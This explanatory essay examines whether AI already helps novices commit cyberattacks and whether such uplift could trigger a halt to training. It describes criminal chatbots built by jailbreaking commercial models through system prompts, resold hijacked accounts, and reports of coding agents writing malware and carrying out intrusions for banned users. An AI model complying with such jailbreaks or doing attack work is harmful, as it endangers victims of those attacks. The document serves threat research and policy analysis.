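# Is AI Already Helping Novices Commit Cyberattacks, and Can That Still Serve as a Trigger for Halting AI Training?

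## What novice uplift means and how it could be shown to be widespread

Novice cyber uplift is the increase in an unskilled person's ability to attack computer systems that comes from using artificial intelligence (AI). The term is used in policy debates about when AI development should slow down or stop. Some people propose using it as a trigger, so that developers stop training more powerful models once AI models give beginners real help with cyberattacks. Others reply that this has already happened. Beginners can buy chatbots advertised for crime, misuse ordinary commercial assistants, or download a model and run it with its safeguards removed. If they are right, either training should have stopped some time ago or the trigger was set at the wrong point.

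*Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, makes a strong version of the reply, claiming that most AI systems, not only the most advanced, can now carry out cyberattacks automatically. But Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied thousands of discussions on criminal forums and found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Both could be true, because the essay is about what the software can do and the forum study is about what beginners do with it.

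In this debate, a threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which some response should follow, such as extra safeguards or a restricted release. A trigger is a threshold whose crossing should stop the training of more capable models. Company policies can contain both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes policies with thresholds at which a company may pause either deployment or further development until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI acted on something close to a trigger in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, partly because an upcoming model might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI was concerned about whether it could contain and monitor such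 a model during development, not about whether the model would help novices.

### What a beginner could do before AI

Breaking into computers once took skill. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier on Security calls this partly bravado, but the members understood the machines. "Script kiddies", by contrast, is a derogatory term for people who run attack tools that someone else wrote, with little idea of how the tools work.

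Hughes and colleagues describe how a market grew up around such people. Criminal programmers first sold tools that were hard to use, so a second trade developed in helping customers set them up. As the tools improved, sellers found that they earned more by selling the tool and the help together as a service, which researchers call cybercrime-as-a-service. Groups came to specialise in single steps. Some break into company networks and sell the access, and others rent out botnets, which are collections of hijacked computers that can flood a website with traffic until it stops responding.

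A beginner with some money could therefore buy much of what an attack requires. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money, and it comes as a kit with the fake login page included. Malware, meaning any software written to do harm, is sold ready to run, including ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Groups with modest skills have had considerable success this way. Geer's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* quotes Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, who counts the crime groups Lapsus$ and Killnet as successful "script kiddies", young or less knowledgeable people who relied on crude traffic floods and on deceiving their targets.

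All of this belongs to the baseline, which is the tools and help a person already has before AI adds anything. A novice who knocks a website offline with a chatbot's help has gained very little if they could have rented the same attack. AI may even be the worse option, since, as Hughes and colleagues point out, older scripts are simple and already fit the ways criminals make money. To help novices much, AI would have to provide something the market provides badly, such as fitting a tool to an unusual target or working out why it failed.

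Whether AI can help a novice carry out an attack depends on the kind of AI. Commercial assistants have guardrails, which are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, including by removing its guardrails. An AI agent runs commands and uses tools over many steps, so it can perform parts of an attack that a chatbot would only explain.

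### Measuring the gain

A novice here is a person with little or no training in attacking computer systems. Studies and policies draw the line in different places. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, and many script kiddies would fall well short of that. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of these weapon types, they excluded people with no relevant training because they believed such people could not act on a model's guidance. That reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, because an AI agent can carry out the steps itself.

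The standard way to measure uplift is an experiment in which researchers divide people at random into a group with AI and a control group without it, set both the same task, and compare. Write *p₁* for the success rate with AI and *p₀* for the success rate without it. Then there are two simple measures:

- uplift as a difference = *p₁* − *p₀*
- uplift as a ratio = *p₁* ÷ *p₀*

In an invented example, AI raises the share of novices who complete a certain attack from 10% to 20%, a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 2. For an easier attack, AI raises the share from 60% to 70%, which is the same difference but a ratio of only about 1.17. Over a thousand attempts, AI adds a hundred successful attacks in both cases, so the added risk to potential victims is the same. But a security team staffed for the old rate would have a much harder time with the first case, where successful attacks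 double, than with the second, where they grow by a sixth.

Ratios also make small changes in rare events look large. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% is a fourfold uplift but only three extra successes per thousand attempts. When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined, which is a practical problem because beginners mostly fail in this field.

Published work measures uplift both as a difference and as a ratio. Gupta and colleagues use a difference, calling an uplift material only if it is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Their survey of earlier studies lists a biology trial by the AI company Anthropic that reported a ratio of 2.53. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also expresses AI-related risk as a multiple of the baseline. Both of the invented attacks above would qualify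 under a rule that requires a ten-point increase, but only the harder one would qualify under a rule that requires a doubling. A trigger that refers to "significant" or "material" uplift without giving a number leaves the choice of rule to whoever applies it.

The word "uplift" is used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, which involve no people.

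Success rates also leave out the people who would never have tried without AI. Suppose that 1,000 beginners attempt an attack without AI and 10%, or 100, succeed. If AI raises the success rate to 20% and draws in 2,000 more beginners, 3,000 people try and 600 succeed. An experiment would show that the success rate had doubled, but the number of successful attacks would have risen sixfold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) tries to account for this by estimating how much time an attack takes and how many novices would be willing to spend it, both with and without an AI assistant. A trial cannot measure how many novices would be willing, because its participants have already agreed to take part.

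How much AI helps a novice also depends on practice. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run such experiments. One of them, from an AI company, expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning the tools. Available uplift, the help a tool could give a novice who used it competently, can therefore exceed realised uplift, the help novices have already turned into working attacks. Another interviewee complained that studies don't clearly separate the two, because a trial measures how well people do with AI today, while those deciding on a release want to know how well people will do in a few years.

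### How the baseline can make uplift disappear

Every figure for uplift depends on which tools the control group can use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. The figures below, again invented, show the uplift from the same series of models under each baseline.

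| Help available to the novice | Success rate | Gain over web search alone | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10% | – | – |
| Web search and model A | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Web search and model B | 18% | 8 points | 4 points |
| Web search and model C | 22% | 12 points | 4 points |
| Web search and model D | 26% | 16 points | 4 points |

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a gain of 10 points. Model C crosses it when compared with web search, but no model crosses it when compared with its predecessor, even though novices succeed more than two and a half times as often at the end of the series as at the start. The gain at each step, expressed as a ratio, shrinks from 1.4 for model A to under 1.2 for model D.

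There is a sensible case for the post-AI baseline, because if an equally capable model is already on the market without safeguards, holding back a new one may protect nobody. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI defended the practice for roughly this reason. The objection, as the table notes, is that small steps add up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls reliance on such comparisons for open-weight releases "a slippery slope". The practice suits a decision about one release much better than it suits a trigger, which is meant to register the total change.

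The more widespread AI help becomes, the less uplift a new model will show against a baseline that includes existing AI tools. A company could truthfully report that its latest model adds almost nothing for beginners, but only because they already have plenty of AI help. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, which compares novices with people who have only the tools of 2021. But once a threshold with a fixed baseline is crossed, it will tend to stay crossed, and people could then easily argue that a trigger that has already been met is useless.

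Experimenters face a similar problem. Participants in a drug trial who are not given the drug can seldom get it, as one of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues, whereas a control group with internet access can easily cheat by using AI. If some do, and the AI helps them, the measured uplift will be too small.

### Four things that "widespread" can mean

Someone who says that novice uplift is widespread may be making any of four claims:

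1. The help is available: a novice who used existing tools competently would do better than with the baseline alone.
2. Novices use it.
3. It works for them, so that they complete attacks at which they would otherwise have failed.
4. Victims suffer harm that they would otherwise have escaped.

Availability is the easiest to test, because researchers can try the tools themselves without waiting for criminals to use them. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) tested ten models on eight tasks of the kind a low-skilled attacker might attempt, and most wrote functionally complete code. Results like these show what help is available, but they cannot show that any beginner has used it.

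Evidence of use comes from forum posts, recovered logs of what people typed into chatbots, and AI companies' records. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and that 560 of them were using AI to write malware. This shows that misuse is real, but not how common it is among beginners in general or whether the malware worked. Novices are also hard to identify. Clumsy code used to give them away, but ITPro reports that AI is making low-skilled and high-skilled attackers harder to tell apart.

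Showing that AI helps novices requires a comparison with similar people who lack it, which experiments can provide. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research institute RAND that measured an 18-point gain for novices on the easiest of three attack chains, the sequences of steps that make up a whole attack. Demonstrations by skilled researchers are weaker evidence. Hughes and colleagues doubt that simulations in which security researchers bypass a model's guardrails and test its abilities are a good guide to crime, where costs, habits and the need to make money help determine which tools people adopt. This is a reasonable objection to treating a laboratory success as proof of a crime wave, but it does not show that AI gives novices no help. Real cases can fill part of the gap if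 investigators establish both that the attacker lacked skill and that the attack was beyond what the attacker could have bought. One well-documented case of this kind would prove that realised uplift exists, but it would take many to show that it is widespread, and there is no agreement on how many.

Showing harm to victims requires records of incidents and losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats incident reports as a separate kind of evidence from uplift studies, but bases its estimates mainly on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Rising losses alone would not show that novice uplift is widespread, because experienced criminals also use AI and losses can rise for unrelated reasons. Published accounts of AI-assisted attacks also need to be read with care, since Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to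 present small experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon.

Some of the four claims can also be true while others are false. A beginner may complete a break-in and make no money from it, because much of the labour in cybercrime is administration, customer management and turning stolen goods into cash. Losses can therefore be low even if a great deal of uplift is available and novices have realised some of it. Anyone drafting a trigger has to decide which of the four claims should set it off. Evidence that uplift is available can arrive before anyone is hurt, though it may overstate what beginners will do. Waiting for harm to victims avoids that error but loses the advance warning.

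## Criminal chatbots: how they are built, sold and used

Criminal chatbots, which their sellers advertise for fraud or hacking, are the best-known form of AI help aimed at beginners. Making one takes less work than the advertisements suggest. The seller needs a model, a way to stop it from refusing, and an interface for customers. The model may be an open-weight one on a machine the seller controls, or a commercial one reached through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a company's model. To stop the refusals, sellers usually use a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its guardrails. They put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the customer's question. Some also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they have chosen. The interface may be a website or a bot on the messaging app Telegram. Security researchers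 call such a product a wrapper because it is a thin layer of software around somebody else's model.

### From WormGPT to its imitators

WormGPT was the first of these products to become famous. Its creator announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a popular hacking forum, and released it that June, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025). Subscriptions cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost around €5,000. It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* explains that GPT-J was appealing because its licence allowed almost any use, so the main obstacle was affording a computer powerful enough to run it.

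The investigative reporter Brian Krebs interviewed WormGPT's creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had previously sold data-stealing malware (Krebs on Security, 2023). The creator said WormGPT had roughly 200 paying customers. He also conceded that, apart from the size of its dataset, it was no different from "any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". By then he had started blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime, although he had launched the product as a way to do "all sorts of illegal stuff". He and his partners closed WormGPT on 8 August 2023, the day the article named him, and blamed the publicity.

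Other people kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. Simonovich gained access to two Telegram bots advertised under that name in October 2024 and February 2025, and extracted their system prompts. One passed its customers' questions to Grok, the commercial model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The other almost certainly ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a further version, WormGPT 4, which went on sale around 27 September 2025. Its sellers would not say which model it used. Another criminal chatbot, FraudGPT, appeared in mid-2023 as an all-round assistant for scammers. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes its later versions as basic wrappers around jailbroken commercial models.

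Xanthorox's developer began advertising the chatbot on darknet forums in February 2025, charged $300 a month and said that it used custom-built models on dedicated servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It readily gave them its system prompt when they asked. Much of the prompt was a jailbreak, which a model built for crime should not need, and the rest gave the chatbot a flirtatious female persona. Xanthorox's answers pointed to Google's Gemini as the underlying model, and Google confirmed that the chatbot had been using its models in breach of its rules.

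The chatbot wrote clear, working malicious code on request. But it could not search the internet, offered no stolen data, and lacked information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. The developer also threatened to close the account of anyone who used it to build phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues suspect that some of these limits were deliberate, since a criminal service that runs on Google's computers has to avoid Google's attention.

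### How well the early products worked

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of the first generation. Its title is the researchers' name for malicious services built on language models. They searched 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground markets and forums, and found 25 that advertised a total of 14 such services. They also searched Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where anyone can publish a custom chatbot, and found 198 free chatbots that would produce malicious content.

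They obtained nine of the 14 services, paying for seven and getting free samples of two. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their cryptocurrency but never sent them access, so the test results don't include the two most famous brands, WormGPT and FraudGPT. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked how well it performed and refused to deal with them.

Lin and colleagues traced the services and free chatbots to eight models by reading source code, watching network traffic and comparing the style of the answers. Four were OpenAI models, two were Anthropic models, and two were uncensored open-weight models. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots. Sellers who depended on someone else's model could suddenly lose their product. Three of the nine services stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024.

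The researchers then sent each service 31 requests taken from the sellers' own advertisements and demonstrations, repeating each one three times. When they requested malicious code, they checked whether the answer compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program. The share that compiled ranged from 5% for XXXGPT to 67% for EscapeGPT, and most of that code got past the antivirus scanners they tried. Code that compiles isn't necessarily harmful, so two security professionals reviewed 30 samples that had passed both checks and judged 26 of them malicious.

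The services were worse at writing phishing emails. WolfGPT produced readable emails that passed a spam filter two-thirds of the time, but no other service managed more than 27%. Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month but did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in a particular program. When asked to write exploits for two published flaws, the services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. The services did slightly better against a deliberately insecure practice application, where seven of 39 programs succeeded. So in 2023 these chatbots could not tailor an attack to a specific target, something the criminal market also does badly for beginners.

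The chatbots' phishing also did not fool people especially well. In a survey, 83 people correctly identified 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 73% of their phishing websites, compared with 69% and 58% of those made before GPT-3.5 existed. The survey left out sender addresses and web addresses, which often reveal an attack in real life, so it compared only the text and design.

These findings are out of date because the models tested date from 2023 or earlier. A wrapper is about as good as the model inside it, and models have improved enormously since then. Xanthorox was already writing sound code in 2025, and Che and colleagues' tests of script-kiddie tasks also suggest improvement. Poor output is therefore a much weaker reason to dismiss criminal chatbots than it was three years ago, though the scams and exaggerated claims persist.

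### What forum users made of them

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines how criminals discussed AI between January and July 2025. The researchers worked with Flare Systems, a threat-intelligence company that employs Paquette. They kept 163 of the 12,707 threads that the company's search tool returned. These came from 21 forums and contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors. The researchers rated about 40% of the threads as showing no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use, so beginners in AI, at least, were well represented.

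Criminal AI products came up in 50 of the threads. WormGPT had 13 mentions, FraudGPT nine and DarkGPT eight, while ChaosGPT, GhostGPT and SpamGPT had three each. Another 21 products had one or two each. Legal AI products came up in 61 threads, and ChatGPT had 32 mentions, more than twice as many as WormGPT.

Many of the people who named a criminal product were trying to find out whether it was real. One user had searched for DarkGPT without success, and another replied that it sounded like marketing to attract newbies. A third warned that FraudGPT and WormGPT were scams. That user also said the original WormGPT had only passed requests to ChatGPT, which contradicts what its creator told Krebs. Others worried that a seller might build a backdoor into the product and use it to take whatever the buyer had stolen.

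Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at an "experimental curiosity stage" in the first half of 2025, and that scams and low-value products were putting people off. They acknowledge that forum posts give an incomplete picture. People who have found something that works have good reason to keep quiet about it, and an unknown number of the posters are undercover security analysts.

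### From branded chatbots to resold access

New brands of criminal chatbot became rarer after the first rush. Sophos, a security company, had counted ten WormGPT-style products by November 2023, but over the next year it found only three new ones on the forums it followed. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* (Ciancaglini and Sancho, Trend Micro, 2026) describes a market that had settled around a handful of sellers by the end of 2025. It found no criminal group running a model that the group had built itself. Sellers were still jailbreaking commercial models, because training a competitive one costs far more than most criminals can afford. Even KawaiiGPT, a free tool that Unit 42 calls a purpose-built malicious model, relied on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2.

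By mid-2026, the more interesting trade was in access to mainstream models. Rapid7 calls most of the "GPT" brands disposable marketing shells and highlights the sale of stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys. An API key is a code that identifies which customer to bill for using a model, so a thief can use a stolen key to run the model at the owner's expense.

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes the same trade. It also describes a new product, accounts from the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that give vetted security professionals fewer restrictions on cyber work. Forum users had begun asking how to get these accounts. One seller first offered them at $140 and later raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. The same seller advertised API keys at 80% off the official price. ReliaQuest could not fully verify these offers, and in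 this market some may well be scams too.

| Product | Date | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, original | 2023 | €60–100 a month | Simonovich |
| DarkGPT | 2023 | $0.78 for 50 messages | Lin and colleagues |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | $300 a month | Sancho and colleagues |
| Google account with a $250-a-month AI subscription | June 2025 | $80 | Dupont and colleagues |
| WormGPT 4 | late 2025 | $50 a month or $220 for life | Unit 42 |
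| Another WormGPT copycat | 2026 | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| Account meant for vetted security teams | 2026 | $140, rising to $600 | ReliaQuest |

The companies disagree somewhat about which models buyers will use. Ciancaglini and Sancho expect criminals to keep relying on jailbroken commercial models, because the uncensored ones that people can run at home are weaker. ReliaQuest sees a lasting shift towards those uncensored models, whose users accept lower quality in exchange for privacy and fewer refusals. Guardrails on commercial models tightened between the periods the two reports cover, which may explain part of the difference.

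For a beginner, a hijacked account is in one way a better purchase than WormGPT, because it gives access to a leading model. But the buyer of an ordinary account still has to get around the model's guardrails, which would explain why people will pay more for an account with looser restrictions. Because criminals can buy hijacked accounts instead, sales of WormGPT-style products could fall while criminal use of AI rises, so counting criminal brands is a poor way to follow the trend.

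### What advertisements and subscriber counts can prove

An advertisement for a criminal chatbot shows that a seller hopes to find customers, not that anyone uses the product. Even so, people who argue that novice uplift is already widespread often point to the size of this market. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggests tracking the share of criminal products that sellers describe as AI-powered, as a sign of where things are heading, but adds that "advertising does not mean adoption".

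Counts of forum mentions are hardly more reliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* reports that the threat-intelligence firm Kela recorded a 219% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics in 2024. Hughes and colleagues, using different data, found that talk of "Dark AI" had declined since early that year. The choice of forums and search terms can evidently reverse the trend. A large percentage rise can also start from very few mentions. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the darknet forum Dread, found AI terms in only 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments. The names of five criminal chatbots appeared 109 times, but those mentions could have come from satisfied customers or from people complaining about a scam.

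Subscriber numbers have a similar weakness, since anyone curious can join a channel, including journalists and security researchers. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, whom Unit 42 calls a "dedicated and active user base", and one of the channels that Simonovich found had about 7,500. Usage figures are also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues report that the malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, against about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. But they picked out the malicious ones partly with a filter for sexual and other "not safe for work" text, so much of that use may have had nothing to do with hacking.

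Payments are stronger evidence of demand. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, made to two WormGPT cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The last arrived five weeks after WormGPT officially closed, and the researchers had paid for access they never received, so some of the revenue probably came from people who got no help.

The best argument that criminal chatbots help novices is that they are convenient. Someone who cannot write a jailbreak or install a model can rent a chatbot from someone who has already done that work. Unit 42 often had KawaiiGPT running in under five minutes. When it asked WormGPT 4 for a script to encrypt a victim's files, it got a working script and a ransom note. Unit 42's researchers concluded that such tools let even novices launch operations that once required knowledgeable hackers.

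The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the testers were professionals who knew what to ask for and could judge the answer, and they did not compare beginners with and without the chatbot. An encryption script also does nothing until somebody gets it onto a victim's computer. Unit 42 remarks that KawaiiGPT's ready-made ransom notes leave the user free to "focus solely on breaching the target system", but that is the hard part for most beginners. Unit 42's tests are reasonable evidence that help is available. It is doubtful that a criminal brand adds much to that help, since according to WormGPT's creator, a customer could have got the same from a free uncensored model.

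Most of this market research comes from companies that sell protection against the threat they describe. Unit 42's article promotes its AI security assessment, Simonovich's ends by recommending his employer's products, and the Xanthorox review mentions a Trend Micro filter for malicious requests. Dupont and colleagues complain that the industry habitually sells through "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". But the same companies produced much of the evidence that criminal chatbots are thin wrappers and often disappointing, and those findings are more trustworthy than the companies' broad statements about beginners because they make the threat look smaller. Ciancaglini and Sancho, for example, write that "the barrier to entry has collapsed" but do not measure what any beginner managed to do.

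## What AI developers report about low-skilled attackers using their models

Companies that run commercial models can see users' conversations, while researchers who test criminal chatbots see advertisements, prices and whatever the sellers let them buy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of what they find in threat-intelligence reports, which describe attackers the company has detected and what those attackers did. These reports are good evidence that real criminals use leading models, but weaker evidence about beginners, because the companies often have to guess how skilled a user is.

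### How a company finds and publishes a case

A case can start with an outside tip, but much of the detection is done by classifiers, programs that scan how people use a model and flag activity that looks harmful. Investigators then read the flagged activity, look for linked accounts and compare their findings with other companies' research. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Once investigators are satisfied that the activity is harmful, the developer bans the accounts, shares technical clues with other companies or governments, and adjusts its detection. It publishes only some cases.

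Developers' reports can miss beginners at several points. OpenAI notes that many requests, such as translating a text or modifying some code, could be either innocent or part of an attack, so it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single messages. A beginner who asks two clumsy questions and gives up is unlikely to leave much of a pattern. Choosing which cases to publish narrows the selection further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones the company found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Cases chosen this way will include many successful attacks even if most attempts fail.

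How much a company can see also depends on the product. When someone asks a chatbot for code and runs it elsewhere, the company sees the code but not what happens next. For example, OpenAI could not verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer did outside ChatGPT. An AI agent runs the commands itself and reads the results, so the company may be able to watch parts of a break-in. This is probably one reason Anthropic's recent reports contain so much more information about victims than OpenAI's October 2025 report.

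### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Single cases cannot show what is common among attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the Anthropic study that ITPro reported on, analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to show which attack techniques the user had been working on, which probably favours busy and persistent users over people who tried once. Four-fifths of the 832 had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming.

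Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or stealing data. The matching produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Half of the accounts had used Claude for 16 or more techniques.

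| What the user wanted Claude's help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of this is preparation. Attackers write and disguise malware before an attack, and beginners could already buy the finished product. But to move through a network, an attacker has to get in first, then work out what is there and adapt to it, which ready-made tools do badly. AI help with that work would matter most to a novice, but only 54 accounts sought it. Guru and colleagues also found relatively little activity aimed at cloud systems or at the software that manages accounts across a company, both common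 targets in real attacks.

The figure of 560 malware writers therefore shows what people in this group most often wanted from Claude, but it doesn't show how many of them used the malware on anyone or could have written it without help.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave every account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is a sum of three parts:

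- threat, up to 35 points, for how clear the user's bad intentions were, how skilled the user seemed, how the user tried to avoid detection, and any other intelligence about them
- vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how far the model could enable the harm the user asked for, and for how risky the product was, with coding agents and direct software access scoring highest
- impact, up to 30 points, for the actual or potential consequences

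Security analysts more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact than add them. A zero for any of the three then makes the whole risk zero, which is sensible for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack with a missing ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to know which users deserved attention. They imagine an inexperienced person who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. If this person got 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact (invented numbers), multiplication would give a risk of zero, whereas addition would give 50 and bring the case to an investigator.

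The researchers acknowledge that, because of this choice, the scores do not measure or predict successful attacks. Someone who wrote dangerous malware but never used it can score well above someone who stole a few passwords with a simple trick.

The score also does not measure novice uplift, although the researchers use it to discuss which attackers gain most from AI. If an expert and a beginner ask for the same malware, the expert might save an afternoon, while the beginner gets something they could never have written. The beginner gains far more, but all else being equal the expert scores higher, because the score awards points for apparent skill.

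### The weak link between skill and risk

To test whether more skilled users were also more dangerous, Guru and colleagues removed the points for skill from each user's score and compared skill with what remained. The correlation was weak (*r* = 0.28), with differences in skill accounting for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Removing the skill points also hardly changed the ranking of the 832 accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order, so the highest scores were not simply due to points for skill.

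Anthropic takes this to mean that an attacker's skill is a poor guide to how much help they get from AI. That would be important if it were right, since it would mean that unskilled people were getting into dangerous territory almost as readily as skilled ones. But there is a duller explanation. Claude itself graded the users' skill, by looking at their prompts and the tools they used. A beginner can paste in an expert's instructions and look skilled, and an expert who has grown used to delegating may write lazy, vague prompts. Mistakes of this kind usually push a correlation towards zero. The standard formula is:

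observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences instead of error. If reliability were 0.5 for both the skill grade and the rest of the score, a true correlation of 0.56 would be measured as 0.28. The 0.5 figure is hypothetical, and Guru and colleagues do not estimate how accurate the grades are. Without such an estimate, it is hard to tell whether skill has stopped mattering or Claude is bad at judging it.

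The kind of help people asked for was the best predictor of a high score. The 54 users who sought help with moving through a network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic concludes that the riskiest users are those who use AI in live, hands-on work. This is plausible, but the scoring method may partly explain the result, since such requests are also the ones that classifiers and investigators would consider harmful.

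### The rise from 33% to 56%

The most widely repeated finding is that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues suggest that attackers were moving from preparation to live operations, and that this included more people of low and middling skill. They give no figure for the low-skilled group, though a novice trigger would depend on it.

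The underlying activity changed less than the risk categories did. In both periods, half of the accounts used Claude for 16 or more techniques. Attempts to list the accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while building attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Work deep inside networks remained rare. The changes point towards live attacks, but they are much smaller than a jump from a third to more than half would suggest.

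Several things other than the attackers could have raised the scores. The researchers say that better detection may have contributed. The scoring method may have too, because users get points for how far the model could enable the harm they ask for. A person who made identical requests of a stronger model could therefore score higher. The help available to that person would really have increased, but they would not necessarily have achieved more. And because the finding is a count of accounts on either side of a cut-off, a modest general rise in scores could move many accounts across it.

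Some coverage lost these distinctions. Help Net Security ran the headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, but the analysis did not count successful attacks. It supports the more limited conclusion that many attackers use a leading model, mostly to prepare for attacks, and that by early 2026 more of them were trying to use it during attacks.

### What the newest reports say about unskilled users

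Anthropic's September 2026 report goes further than the June analysis. One of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and the company writes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by the speed, scale and depth of the attack. That is the right comparison, but nobody observed the same attackers working without AI, so when Anthropic writes that a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, it is relying on the judgement of experienced investigators, not a measurement.

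Much of the claim is also about labour rather than skill. If one competent hacker can now do the work of a team of ten, victims are worse off, but novices have gained nothing. The report repeatedly conflates the two, for example when it says that AI lowers both "the skill threshold and labor required per campaign". Its evidence on labour is much stronger. One group of intruders took access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

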